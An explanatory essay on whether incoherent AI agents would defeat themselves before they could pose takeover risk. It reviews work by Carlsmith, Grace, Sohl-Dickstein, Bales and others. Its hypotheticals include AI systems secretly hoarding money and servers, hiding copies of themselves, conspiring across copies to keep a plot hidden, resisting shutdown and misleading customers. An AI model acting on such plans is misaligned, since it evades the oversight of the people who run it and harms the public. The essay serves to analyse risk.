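# Whether incoherent AI agents would be too self-defeating to pose catastrophic risk

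## What is meant by an incoherent agent, and why it matters for AI risk

An agent here is anything that acts to bring about outcomes, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. It is incoherent if its choices, plans or parts do not fit together as the pursuit of one stable set of goals. Most people are incoherent in some way. For example, someone might save for a house but gamble at the weekend, or resolve on Sunday to do something they will not want to do on Wednesday.

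People who warn that artificial intelligence (AI) could take power from humanity usually have in mind a system that pursues its goals consistently. A system that kept changing course might waste its resources or drop its plans before it got close to that kind of power. Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, argued in an essay on what he called the hot mess theory of intelligence that fear of a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals assumes the AI will also be "supercoherent", meaning much more coherent than any human or human institution. He doubted that it would be. *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment* reads the essay's reassurance as the idea that an incoherent AI would sabotage itself, and replies that people sabotage themselves too and still control the Earth. Whether that reply works depends a good deal on what "incoherent" means, and people use the word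 for several different faults.

### The argument from power-seeking

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, set out the worry in six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. By 2070, (1) it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what power over humans would bring them, and beat the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as research, strategy and persuasion. (2) There will be strong incentives to build such systems. (3) Systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive enough to deploy. (4) Some deployed systems will seek power and do more than a trillion dollars' worth of damage in total. (5) Some of this power-seeking will grow until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity. (6) That will be an existential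 catastrophe, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Carlsmith put the probability that all six premises are true at about 5% in April 2021 and raised it to more than 10% in May 2022.

Power-seeking means gaining or keeping resources, influence or freedom from correction because they help with other goals. Money and computing power are useful both for curing a disease and for winning elections, so one might expect agents with very different goals to seek them. Philosophers and AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help many agents reach their goals from the claim that many agents will in fact pursue it. The second claim doesn't follow from the first without a further assumption. Many writers assume that AI systems have goals and optimise for them. Thorstad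 remarks that this may not be obvious, but he doesn't pursue the point. He objects instead that an agent with several goals may care too much about the others to grab power for the sake of one.

Thorstad leaves aside the complaint that "planning in pursuit of objectives" seems to presuppose fixed objectives that govern everything the system does. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that a system can push towards an outcome in many circumstances without taking every effective opportunity to bring it about. She calls such systems pseudo-agents, and imagines one that works to make Walmart profitable. It forecasts demand and makes strategic plans, but it does not build nanotechnology to manipulate everybody's brains, because that is not the pattern of behaviour its designers gave it. By Grace's definition, every real agent, including humans, is a pseudo-agent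 to some degree, because no physical system could do the computation that perfect optimisation requires. She doubts that economic pressure will push AI systems very far towards perfect optimisation.

Carlsmith anticipated some of this. His section on agentic planning uses the example of a person who plans a trip from New York to San Francisco and then makes the trip. He counts a system as a planner if it uses a model of the world to predict the results of its actions and chooses actions whose results rate well by its criteria, or if it does something close enough to this that we can predict its behaviour on that basis. MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves, counts as a planner, but a thermostat or a robot that twitches at random does not.

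Carlsmith then lists what he is not assuming. The system need not plan in all circumstances, and its objectives need not be simple, long-term, or constant across circumstances. It may consist of many interacting parts, none of which plans by itself. He also does not assume that it is helpful to think of the system as maximising expected utility (a formal standard of consistent choice, explained below), and he says at the start of the report that he aims to avoid relying on such models. So his argument as stated is compatible with a fair amount of incoherence, though it is harder to say how much and of which sort.

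### Four faults under one name

Sohl-Dickstein's essay shows how loosely people use the word "coherence". He asked six volunteers, who all had or were working towards doctorates, to sort 60 AI models, organisms, well-known people and institutions by coherence. Because he was unsure how to put the question, he phrased it three ways: how well a single fixed utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a self-consistent set of goals, and how free the entity is of self-undermining behaviour. The volunteers' orderings differed wildly, whereas five others who sorted the same entities by intelligence largely agreed with one another. Sohl-Dickstein suspected that the coherence raters had interpreted the question differently. His phrasing left room for this, since an entity could do well on one version of the question and badly on another.

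An agent can be incoherent in at least four distinct ways: its preferences may break the rules of consistent choice, it may not carry out its plans, its answers may vary between attempts, and its parts or projects may be poorly integrated.

#### Preferences that break the axioms

The first fault concerns what an agent would choose if someone offered it a pair of options. The standard of consistency comes from expected utility theory. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces the theory with a bet on a fair coin that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails. Its expected monetary value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = £3. Expected utility works in the same way, except that it replaces money with utilities, numbers that represent how desirable the agent finds each outcome, and it takes its probabilities from the agent's own degrees of belief. For an act *a* the formula is

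EU(*a*) = Σ Cr(*s*) × U(*s*ₐ),

where *s* runs over the ways the world might be, Cr(*s*) is the agent's degree of belief in each, and U(*s*ₐ) is the utility of what happens if the agent does *a* in that case.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to leave her umbrella at home when there is an 80% chance of getting wet without it. She assigns a utility of 10 to staying dry with her hands free, 7 to staying dry while carrying an umbrella, and 0 to getting wet. Leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2, while taking it has one of 7. An expected utility maximiser acts as if it chose the option with the highest expected utility, so it would take the umbrella.

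An agent does not need to do sums in its head to qualify. Mathematicians have proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. Bales lists four:

- **Completeness**: for any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity**: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then it likes A at least as much as C.
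- **Continuity**: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up a certain B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.
- **Independence**: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a gamble that might yield A to the same gamble with B in A's place.

An agent has coherent preferences if they satisfy the axioms, one of which is completeness. An agent with complete preferences doesn't always have a favourite, because it can be indifferent between options. In *Rationality*, Collins describes a traveller torn between two holiday destinations. If she were indifferent, she could flip a coin and be equally satisfied either way, but she can't settle the matter like this if her preferences are incomplete.

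Violations of transitivity are easier to see. Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* cites an example from Steve Omohundro, an early writer on AI risk. Someone who prefers being in Berkeley to being in San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose will spend a lot of time taking taxis from one city to the next.

An AI system could end up in the same position by following a rule that looks sensible. Suppose a purchasing assistant compares suppliers two at a time. If their prices are within a dollar, it picks the better product, and otherwise it picks the cheaper one. Supplier A sells the best paper at $12, B sells middling paper at $11, and C sells the worst at $10. The assistant prefers A to B and B to C on quality, but it prefers C to A on price. No set of scores can represent these cyclic preferences, because A's score would have to be higher than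 B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

An agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the agent but together leave it with a sure loss. Suppose the agent starts with A and is willing to pay one cent for each improvement.

| Swap | The agent gives up | The agent gets | Why it accepts | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | It prefers C to A | 1 cent |
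| 2 | C | B | It prefers B to C | 2 cents |
| 3 | B | A | It prefers A to B | 3 cents |

The agent is back where it began, three cents poorer, and will accept the first swap again if its preferences have not changed. In a similar example from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), a new professor bribes a corrupt dean at each exchange among three employment contracts. He ends up with the contract he was first offered and has lost $60. One paid swap is enough for a loss. In Arbital's version, which uses slices of pizza, the agent pays a penny for one swap and makes the other two for free.

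An agent is exploitable, as the term is used here, if the structure of its preferences opens it to a money pump. An agent with coherent preferences can still lose money to fraud or threats, but a money pump requires only a trader who knows the agent's preferences and offers swaps that the agent wants. Some writers infer that a highly capable AI must act as an expected utility maximiser, because it would presumably not leave itself open to such losses. Bales reconstructs this argument and rejects it.

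#### Plans that are not carried out

An agent may have consistent preferences at every moment and still fail to do what it set out to do. Carlsmith's later essay *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* lists the conditions an AI system must meet before it could rationally try to take over the world. The system must be able to plan, and its planning must drive its behaviour in the case at hand. The plans it considers must include some that involve taking over. It must also have what Carlsmith calls adequate execution coherence, meaning that its future behaviour is consistent enough to carry out the plan it chooses now.

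Carlsmith's everyday example of failure is a person who resolves to go to the gym every day and does not go. The AI equivalent is a system that chooses a plan and later makes it fail by pursuing a contradictory priority. For example, a coding agent might begin a week-long job moving a company's records to a new database, decide on the third day that the old database needs tidying, and delete the copies it has already made.

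How much consistency is "adequate" for this condition depends on the plan. Someone who skips the gym one day in ten will probably still get fit, but the same rate of lapses could be fatal when defusing a bomb. The plan's length also matters. Carlsmith's related condition about time requires the system to care about results far enough ahead for a takeover to succeed and for the power to be useful, and he expects many takeover plans to require a decent amount of patience.

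When Carlsmith restated the list in February 2025, he described the failure as a system abandoning its plan, or undermining it by pursuing other priorities. He thought developers were already aiming for execution coherence, since they want systems that can finish a science experiment or a week of programming. He added that if developers assemble an agent from separate modules, his analysis applies to the agent as a whole. The agent might be able to keep to a plan even if one of its modules could not do so by itself.

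#### Answers that vary between attempts

A tired teacher may give the same essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday. Language models, the AI systems that produce text, are inconsistent in a similar way. Sohl-Dickstein observed in 2023 that when a model behaved unexpectedly, the behaviour was poorly thought out and changed with small details in the wording of the request, or with the random seed, a number that controls the randomness in the model's choice of words. The cause was almost never a clear goal that competed with the model's instructions.

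Being unreliable in this way is different from being consistently wrong. People can correct for a clock that always runs ten minutes slow once they know about the fault, but they can't predict the error of a clock that is fast on some days and slow on others, even if its average error is no larger. Researchers can measure this difference in AI models as error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between repeated attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

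An agent can behave in varied ways and still be coherent. A commenter on Sohl-Dickstein's essay *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* suggested that more intelligent things live in a wider range of environments and so do more kinds of things, which observers mistake for incoherence. An amoeba does so few things that it has little chance to look inconsistent. A person who is blunt with colleagues and gentle with children may have the same aim with both.

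#### Parts and projects that are poorly integrated

Large organisations are a familiar example of incoherence. A company's purchasing department might keep buying components for a product that the design department has dropped, because nobody told purchasing, even though both departments are competent and doing their jobs. Similarly, when several AI agents share a task, one might write temporary files that it will need later, and another, whose job is to save disk space, might delete them. A single model might have the same trouble across projects, for instance if it pursued an aim in a conversation with one user and had no way to resume it with the next.

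### One fault without the others

Showing that AI systems have one of these faults does not show that they have the others. The purchasing assistant with cyclic preferences may have no other fault. It can give the same verdict every time it is asked, complete every order it places, and be a single program with no parts that could conflict.

The gym-goer's preferences can be complete and transitive on any given day. On Sunday, he ranks his options for Wednesday evening as exercise first, then reading, then television. When Wednesday comes, he reverses the ranking. If this happens every week, the change isn't random either, and a friend could predict when he will give up.

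An agent can be incoherent in one way and coherent in others. A model that multiplies long numbers might get a random digit wrong in one run out of ten, yet always rank the right answer above a wrong one and keep working until it has an answer. Similarly, a company can produce components it doesn't want because nobody told the department that makes them, even if its board has fully consistent preferences and its departments finish what they start and behave the same way every week.

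These kinds of incoherence overlap a little. Bales interprets preferences as dispositions to choose, so an agent whose choices varied randomly enough would have no settled preferences for the axioms to describe. One kind can also cause another. A random error at step 40 of a long task may send every later step in the wrong direction, so that the agent ends up abandoning its plan.

### Takeover and other catastrophes

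Carlsmith contrasts the harm from power-seeking AI with the damage from a plane crash or nuclear meltdown. Such damage can be terrible, but it is passive. Radioactive contamination is hard to clean up, but it doesn't try to avoid the clean-up, whereas a power-seeking AI system would work against the people trying to stop it. He grants that systems that don't seek power may also do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they won't fight to keep that power when humans intervene. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people would fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale.

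Sohl-Dickstein makes nearly the same distinction. In his view, an AI that narrowly pursues the wrong goal could be an existential threat, while one that pursues no consistent goal poses risks more like those of industrial accidents or misinformation. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) uses the term "takeover catastrophe" for AI disempowering humanity, and points out that anyone who denies that AI with the wrong goals makes this likely must hold that such an AI is unlikely to seek power to excess. One possible reason to hold this is that the AI would be incoherent.

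Carlsmith notes that an AI system that ends up seeking takeover might at first want only somewhat more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival, as many power-seeking humans do, though he expects that such systems would at some point aim at takeover directly. Execution coherence matters most at that later stage, when a system has to gain power against opposition and then keep it. Causing an accident does not require such coherence, so a system that could not pursue any goal for a week might still wreck a power grid in an afternoon. Whether incoherent agents could take over is therefore a separate question from whether they could do catastrophic damage in some other way.

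## The case that incoherent agents would defeat themselves

Taking over the world would be a long project. An AI system that attempted it would probably need money, computing power and people willing to help, and it would have to hold on to each of these while it worked on the next. An incoherent system might keep spoiling its own work. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To gain lasting power over humanity, an AI system would have to complete many steps that depend on one another, while people tried to stop it.
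2. Incoherent agents tend to undo such steps, abandon them, or lose what they gained from them.
3. Advanced AI systems will be incoherent.
4. Therefore, advanced AI systems are unlikely to take power over humanity.

A long plan is fragile if failing any one step ruins it. For a plan with 100 steps, an agent that has a 99% chance of completing each step has a 37% chance of finishing. If its chance at each step is 95%, its chance of finishing falls to about 0.6%. But if the less reliable agent could notice each failure and retry the step once, its chance of finishing would rise to about 78%.

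So a lot depends on whether the agent can correct its mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, point out that random variation in a model's behaviour usually builds up over a series of actions unless something corrects it, and that real-world actions are often irreversible. An agent attempting a takeover would have trouble recovering from mistakes because people would try to stop it. For example, engineers who catch a system copying itself to an outside server are unlikely to give it another chance.

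But Premise 1 doesn't cover every way of losing control. In her outline of the case for AI risk, Grace distinguishes AI that destroys humanity rapidly from AI that gradually comes to control the future because it can get power and resources more easily than humans. The gradual route may not require a plan. If companies hand one job after another to AI because it does the work more cheaply, humans could lose control without any system ever carrying out a hundred steps in order.

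### Three ways to spoil a plan

A money pump is one way an agent could lose what it has gained. Suppose an AI system has secretly saved money to rent computers, and has cyclic preferences among the three companies that offer them. A broker who noticed could keep moving the system's work from one company to the next, taking a commission each time, until the savings ran out.

An incoherent agent loses resources this way only if it fails to notice what is happening, and people disagree about how much a capable agent would lose. The losses might matter more if the agent had rivals. Grace (2021) suggests that coherent agents may have some advantage in competition with incoherent ones, so an AI system with incoherent preferences might lose resources to a human or another AI with more coherent ones.

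An agent could also fail because its parts or copies work against each other. Suppose a company runs thousands of copies of the same AI system, and one that handles purchasing sets aside some servers for its own later use. Another copy that audits spending finds the unexplained servers and reports them. The first copy's plan could then fail even though both copies are competent, because they are pursuing different goals.

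The need for secrecy makes this problem worse. If 5,000 copies know about a plot and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving it away, the plot has less than a 1% chance of staying secret. That calculation assumes the copies are independent, but copies of one model have the same training, so they might agree with each other much more than human conspirators do. A single copy might also act without telling the rest.

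A co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* relied on this sort of disunity when replying to a critic. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the critic imagined a model whose errors came almost entirely from variation between attempts, with a variance of 1 in 1,000 and a bias (a consistent tendency to err in one direction) of 1 in a million, and asked why anyone should conclude that it would not coherently pursue goals contrary to human interests. The co-author replied that this would be a much better position to be in. If the model pursued a goal that nobody had trained it to pursue, the goal would not be consistent across copies or over time. The co-author added that this could still go wrong.

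The reply depends on the assumption that variation in a model's errors on test questions tells us about variation in any unwanted goals it has. That may be true, but it needs separate support. A chess player, for example, might blunder differently in every game while wanting to win all of them.

The third possibility is that the agent loses interest, as Carlsmith's gym-goer does. A commenter in the same discussion sees someone who keeps making and dropping the same commitment as an agent whose parts push in opposite directions at different times. An AI system might hide a copy of itself on a rented server, turn to another project three weeks later, and stop paying the rent, so that the rental company wipes the server. If an engineer finds the old contract, the system is worse off than if it had never started, because people now know what to look for.

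Abandonment does the most damage to plans that need continuous work or have to stay hidden. Some gains last without that attention, such as money in a bank account, which will still be there after a month of neglect, or a password, which will still work if nobody has changed it.

### Why expect advanced AI to be incoherent?

Sohl-Dickstein supports premise 3 by observing that humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet pursue inconsistent goals and sabotage themselves. He also argues that acting only to maximise one utility function is an extremely strong constraint, which should become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and therefore more complex. The results of his 2023 survey supported the premise too, although he called the survey a pilot experiment and its results suggestive rather than definitive.

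Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, make the point about complexity more mathematically. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning that each word or action it produces moves it from one state to another. An optimiser is a dynamical system whose moves serve to improve one fixed score. Optimisers have "measure zero" among all possible dynamical systems, which roughly means that a system picked at random would have no chance of being one. Developers therefore have to train a model to act as an optimiser, just as they have to train it to pursue the right goals. Hägele and colleagues say it is unclear which of these two properties will prove more robust.

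The measure-zero argument gives little support to premise 3. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* endorses a rebuttal that its author asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to write. Systems that produce grammatical English and systems that do arithmetic also have measure zero, but developers build both because they don't pick systems at random. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors accepted this and said it was the point, since developers almost always have to work hard for any property they want. But then the argument shows only that coherence takes work, and companies that want AI to finish long, difficult tasks are already doing that work.

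The paper's experiments offer better support. Error-incoherence rose when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. One author later agreed that the word "coherence" had caused a lot of confusion, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what the experiments measured. But if premise 3 is about varied errors, the conclusion doesn't follow, because premise 2 is about agents that undo or abandon their plans. To use the experiments in this argument, someone has to show that models whose errors vary a lot also fail to carry out their plans, even when the plan is a takeover.

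### Pseudo-agents

Grace offers a different reason to doubt that advanced AI will pursue its goals relentlessly. Her pseudo-agents pass up some chances to bring about their outcome. She places them on a spectrum, which she illustrates with devices that keep a room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. An ordinary thermostat is at one end. A thermostat with a better algorithm is further along, followed by one that also controls the windows intelligently. A system close to the other end upgrades the house, pays for research, influences the owner's culture and builds a vast mining empire to keep the room at that temperature.

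Grace thinks there may be many useful systems that are less like utility maximisers than humans are, which she calls weak pseudo-agents. They neither look for new ways to reach their outcome nor change themselves to pursue it more consistently. She imagines one made of a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". Such a system might reliably tidy a house, but it would not tend to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes happened to make it think about improving itself.

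Even a system that tried to improve itself might not succeed. Grace gives the example of an agent that prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. It notices that it sometimes treats oranges as better than pears and sometimes as worse, so it decides to value them equally. This doesn't remove the cycle, because the agent still prefers apples to bananas, is indifferent between bananas and oranges and now between oranges and pears, and prefers pears to apples. Grace suspects that most attempts at self-correction would go better, but she isn't sure.

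Grace doubts the economic pressure partly because buyers may not want maximisers. If small errors in a maximiser's goal lead to very bad results, they will cause trouble for its owner long before they destroy the world. Employers often prefer staff who predictably follow the rules to staff who promote the company's success in ways nobody foresaw, and buyers of AI might have the same preference. She expects the market to favour somewhat more agency than would be best for society, because some of the harm will fall on people other than the buyers.

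A weak pseudo-agent such as the house-tidying system would be safe because it never tries to gain power, whereas the agents in the three examples above try but spoil their own attempts. If all AI systems were like the house-tidier, premise 2 would be irrelevant, and the case for reassurance would rest on how narrow their behaviour was.

Grace doesn't predict that AI will turn out like this. She presents pseudo-agents as one of several gaps in the argument for AI risk, and says at the start that a gap may be fillable and that she may even think it probably is. She also says that humans might not be very far along the spectrum towards utility maximisation, but already seem close enough to be alarming. On her view, some level of goal-directedness would bring disaster, and AI systems are approaching it at some speed. Both the level and the speed are empirical matters, which can't be settled just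 by identifying a pressure towards coherence.

### How much the argument claims

Someone who finds incoherence reassuring might believe that incoherent agents cannot take over, that they are less likely to take over than coherent ones, or that they are less likely to take over than equally capable coherent ones.

Nobody seems to have argued that incoherence makes takeover impossible, let alone that it rules out catastrophe. Sohl-Dickstein concludes only that building highly general AI is unlikely to result in superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal. In a footnote, he lists other existential risks from AI that seem to him at least as plausible, including a world war in which all sides use AI to target civilians with weapons of mass destruction. A commenter on *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023) who is sympathetic to the hot mess theory says that a superintelligent hot mess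 could still be an existential risk, though probably only if humans were a real threat to it.

Hägele and colleagues are also cautious. They think future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the coherent pursuit of goals that nobody trained for. Their claim is about the mix of failures, not how many there will be. After the paper came out, a co-author agreed that some of the writing had overstated the implications, especially for superintelligence, and the team revised its blog post.

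Hägele and colleagues make an important exception for goals that developers train for by mistake. Suppose a company trains a sales assistant to maximise its sales figures, and the assistant learns to mislead customers. The assistant is doing what the company trained it to do, even though the company wanted something else. They worry that as such a model became more capable, its random errors and its deviations from the training objective would both shrink, leaving the gap between the training objective and the intended one as the main source of error. The model would then be consistently wrong. If the badly chosen goal also gave it a reason to seek power, premise 3 would be no reason to think it safe.

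The claim that incoherent agents are less likely to take over is more widely held, and even some people who reject the reassurance accept it. One commenter replying to *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* thinks the classic arguments for AI risk still hold despite Sohl-Dickstein's objection. The commenter grants that less coherent systems will struggle to take over the world, but expects them to struggle in the marketplace too.

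Whether this makes the world safer depends on how capable the incoherent systems are. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that the capability an entity brings to an objective is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a made-up example, a system with a total capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8, while one with a total capability of 100 that applies only 30% coherently has an effective capability of 30. The second system is nearly four times as effective despite being much less coherent. Sohl-Dickstein acknowledges that effectiveness could rise even as coherence falls, and says that researchers should test this experimentally.

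The remaining claim is that incoherence makes takeover less likely at a given level of capability. This is the easiest version to defend, since it only requires that self-sabotage is usually a handicap. But even if it is true, the danger could grow every year if capability grows quickly enough. The claim also needs a measure of capability that doesn't already include coherence. If we measure capability by the length of the projects a system can finish, then a high-scoring system can finish long projects despite its incoherence, and we can't lower our estimate of the risk because it is incoherent in other ways.

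### Accidents and how far people could contain them

People who hold this view concede that incoherent AI can do serious harm. Hägele and colleagues warned in an earlier version of their blog post, quoted in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, that "Incoherent AI isn't safe AI". They imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, so the plant melts down. The AI abandons its task halfway through, just as it might abandon a takeover.

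Sohl-Dickstein thinks this kind of failure would at least be less likely to surprise us, because incoherence would be obvious at every stage of development, whereas a coherent AI with the wrong goal might cooperate until it could gain by turning on people. This is plausible for common faults, but not for rare ones. If a plant's control system loses track of its task on average once every 10,000 hours, engineers who test it for 1,000 hours have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong.

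Accidents should also be easier to contain than power-seeking if, as Carlsmith argues, the system responsible is limited to its existing power and won't resist correction. But an incoherent system may seek power some of the time. It might accept correction in most circumstances but sometimes resist it, for example when an engineer tries to shut it down in the middle of a project it happens to care about that day. Even brief resistance could make an accident much harder to deal with.

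Even an AI that never resists being switched off may fail too quickly for anyone to intervene. One that controlled a bank's payments could send the bank's reserves to the wrong accounts within a few minutes. But it could only send money that the bank had allowed it to control. The damage from a fast accident depends mostly on how much people have entrusted to the system.

Copying an AI makes its failures harder to contain, although incoherence can sometimes help by spreading failures out over time. Suppose 1,000 power plants use the same AI, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance every day of losing track of its task. If the lapses are independent, there will be about one a day across all the plants. This would be terrible, but people would probably remove the AI from the other plants after the first few accidents. If every copy instead has the same hidden flaw, one unusual event that affects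 all the plants could make them fail together without warning.

Errors that vary at random are less likely to cause a simultaneous disaster than errors that every copy makes in the same situation. But some kinds of incoherence are quite regular. If a purchasing assistant has cyclic preferences, all of its copies will probably have the same cycle, so a swindler who learns to exploit one can exploit the rest.

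Irreversible failures are the hardest cases for Carlsmith's argument. If an AI system wrongly reports an incoming nuclear attack and a government retaliates, people can't stop the war by switching off the AI. If an AI that runs a laboratory carelessly lets a dangerous virus escape, the virus will keep spreading whether or not the AI cooperates with the clean-up. In both cases the AI needs little power of its own, because the government or the virus does the rest of the damage.

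Carlsmith notes in a footnote that pathogens and computer viruses are closer to the threat he has in mind than nuclear contamination is, because they are optimised to copy themselves, though they lack the relevant kind of agency and intelligence. People have a better chance against a virus, which can't plan around a quarantine, than against an AI that can, but they might still lose. An accident that damaged only what the AI controlled would be much easier to recover from.

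## The case that capable agents would shed costly incoherence

The self-defeat argument assumes that an incoherent agent will stay incoherent, but an agent that keeps losing money has a reason to find out why. Take the AI system that rents computers from three companies and pays a broker a commission each time it moves. If it checks its accounts, it can see that it has paid for nine moves and is back with the company it started with. It might then decide to stay there.

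On this view, self-defeating behavior is a passing stage. A weak AI system might waste effort by working against itself, but as it became more capable, it would notice more of this waste and get better at stopping it. Its developers would also be trying to stop it.

### Agents that repair themselves

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, or "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In his view, a goal-seeking system will tend to study how it works and improve itself. As it does, it will tend to clarify its goals, express them as a utility function, and act roughly like the rational agents of economic theory.

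*AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2009) uses the example of a chess program whose owners also want it to play checkers. Before each action, the program must decide which game to play and how to weigh one against the other. A utility function would settle this by giving every outcome a score. Without one, the program might keep switching between the games and lose both on time.

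Omohundro says that a system can always represent its preferences with a utility function unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing in return. A system that found such a vulnerability in itself would presumably want to remove it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, another early writer on AI risk, defends a similar idea in the Arbital essay on coherent decisions. One of his examples shows that incoherence can waste resources even when no swindler is involved. A hospital administrator wants only to save as many lives as his budget allows. He can spend $1 million on a liver transplant that will save one life, or $10,000 on hygiene training that should save 100. If he pays for the transplant and turns down the training, he could have saved more lives with the same money. An administrator who never makes such mistakes will act as if he put a consistent price on a life, even if he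 never consciously sets that price.

Yudkowsky doesn't expect perfect coherence, because considering every possibility in a complicated problem takes too much computation. But he suggests that a powerful AI might have no incoherence that people could see. If its choices were still circular in some way that was too hard for it to compute, people would miss it too. They could then hardly rely on the AI's incoherence for protection, since they wouldn't know where to find it.

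*More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also describes an AI that starts as a mess and later matures. The passage is about friendliness rather than coherence, and warns that whatever makes "an overgrown mess of an AI" seem friendly will probably not keep it friendly once it matures and creates new options for itself.

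*AI prediction case study 5*, a critique of Omohundro's paper, identifies a gap in his reasoning. According to the critique, the expected utility theorem implies that an agent that breaks the axioms will predictably lose assets in certain circumstances, but it does not directly imply that the agent will be driven to change. To change, the agent has to notice the loss, trace it to its own preferences, and be able to alter them. A purchasing assistant that keeps no record of past orders will never notice that it is cycling through the same ones. An assistant that does notice may still be unable to change its preferences, just as a person may be unable to stop liking chocolate.

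Bales also finds it unclear whether we should expect AI systems to modify themselves, even though software can do this more easily than people can. He looks to other pressures instead.

### Developers who want finished work

As Carlsmith observed, developers want AI systems that can finish long jobs. They therefore have a reason to stop a system from undoing its own work, whether or not the system notices the problem. Bales expects people to work hard to make AI more capable, to keep and deploy the systems that perform best, and to use AI systems to improve others.

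In reinforcement learning, a common training method, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the behaviour in its successful attempts more likely. Suppose a model tries to move a company's records to a new database in 100 trial runs, and in 30 of them it starts tidying the old database instead. If those 30 runs fail the final test, training will make that behaviour less likely, even if the model doesn't understand why it failed or care that it did.

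This pushes models towards execution coherence but may do nothing for preference coherence. A model could learn to finish every database job and still have cyclic preferences among paper suppliers, because the test never involves paper. Training has also left faults in the tasks it does cover, as the varied errors in the experiments by Hägele and colleagues show.

It is also unclear how this training affects goals that nobody intended. Developers reward a model for sticking to the plans they assign, but it might not stick to a plan for taking over. It may have learned to finish whatever it starts, or only the tasks it is given. If unwanted goals vary between copies and over time, as a co-author of *The Hot Mess of AI* expects, the narrower habit would do little to help a model carry out a takeover.

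But developers have reasons to want agents that stick to their goals in general. Nobody can write out every step of a month-long project, so a useful agent has to set some goals for itself and keep to them. If it decides on Monday to test a backup before deleting anything, it should still follow that decision on Friday, even though nobody told it to run the test.

### Three premises about expected utility

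Bales's target is a stronger claim than a general tendency towards consistency, namely that advanced AI will act as an expected utility maximiser. He states the argument for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that can do scientific, economic, political and military thinking roughly as well as people can. It has three premises:

- **Exploitability**: for each of the four axioms, there is a money pump that works on agents who violate it.
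- **Avoidance**: AGI will not be open to money pumps.
- **Informativeness**: knowing that AGI will act as if it maximised expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

If Exploitability and Avoidance are both true, AGI will satisfy all the axioms and so will behave as if it were maximising expected utility. This conclusion is useful only if Informativeness is also true. Bales rejects all three premises.

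#### An axiom without a money pump

Exploitability fails because, according to Bales, nobody has found a money pump for continuity. This axiom requires an agent to accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome for the sake of a better one. A medical AI might prefer that its patient recover without pain, rank recovery with a headache second, and rank the patient's death last. It violates continuity if it refuses to give a painkiller that has any chance of killing the patient, even one in a billion.

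Someone could charge this AI a penny to remove a 10% risk of death, and also a penny to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Bales calls such an agent quasi-exploitable. It does not suffer a sure loss, because it gets something it wants for its penny, though it may seem to overpay.

Bales is not convinced that AGI would avoid being quasi-exploitable. A system designed to promote wellbeing might treat the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad, and so pay a fixed price to avoid any chance of it. A swindler might then promise it an infinite benefit for £100. But the system could work out that the swindler was probably lying and that the £100 would do more for its cause elsewhere.

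Defenders of the argument could drop continuity, though the remaining axioms may put too few limits on behaviour to predict much. Bales thinks keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption may be more promising. Either way, the medical AI doesn't support the hope that incoherent agents will defeat themselves, because even if it spent a lot of money on tiny risks, it would be spending it on what it cares about most.

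#### The price of consistency

Bales agrees that heavy investment in AGI will probably make it less exploitable, but he thinks making it fully immune would probably not be worth the expense. The benefit is modest because an exploitable agent loses nothing unless someone can and does exploit it. Companies, for example, can do well even though majority votes on their boards can produce cyclic preferences.

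Removing inconsistencies takes effort that developers could spend on something else. Someone who trades shares with an AI system may be able to take its money simply by understanding the market better. A developer worried about such losses might do better to improve the system's financial reasoning than to check its preferences for cycles.

Perfect consistency may also take more computing power than any agent has. If a decision depends on 30 facts, each of which may be true or false, there are more than a billion possible combinations. An agent that merely acts as if it maximised expected utility faces the same problem, because it must still somehow arrive at the same answers. An agent can make the calculation manageable by ignoring some of the facts, at the risk of missing something important, or by approximating and accepting some inconsistency.

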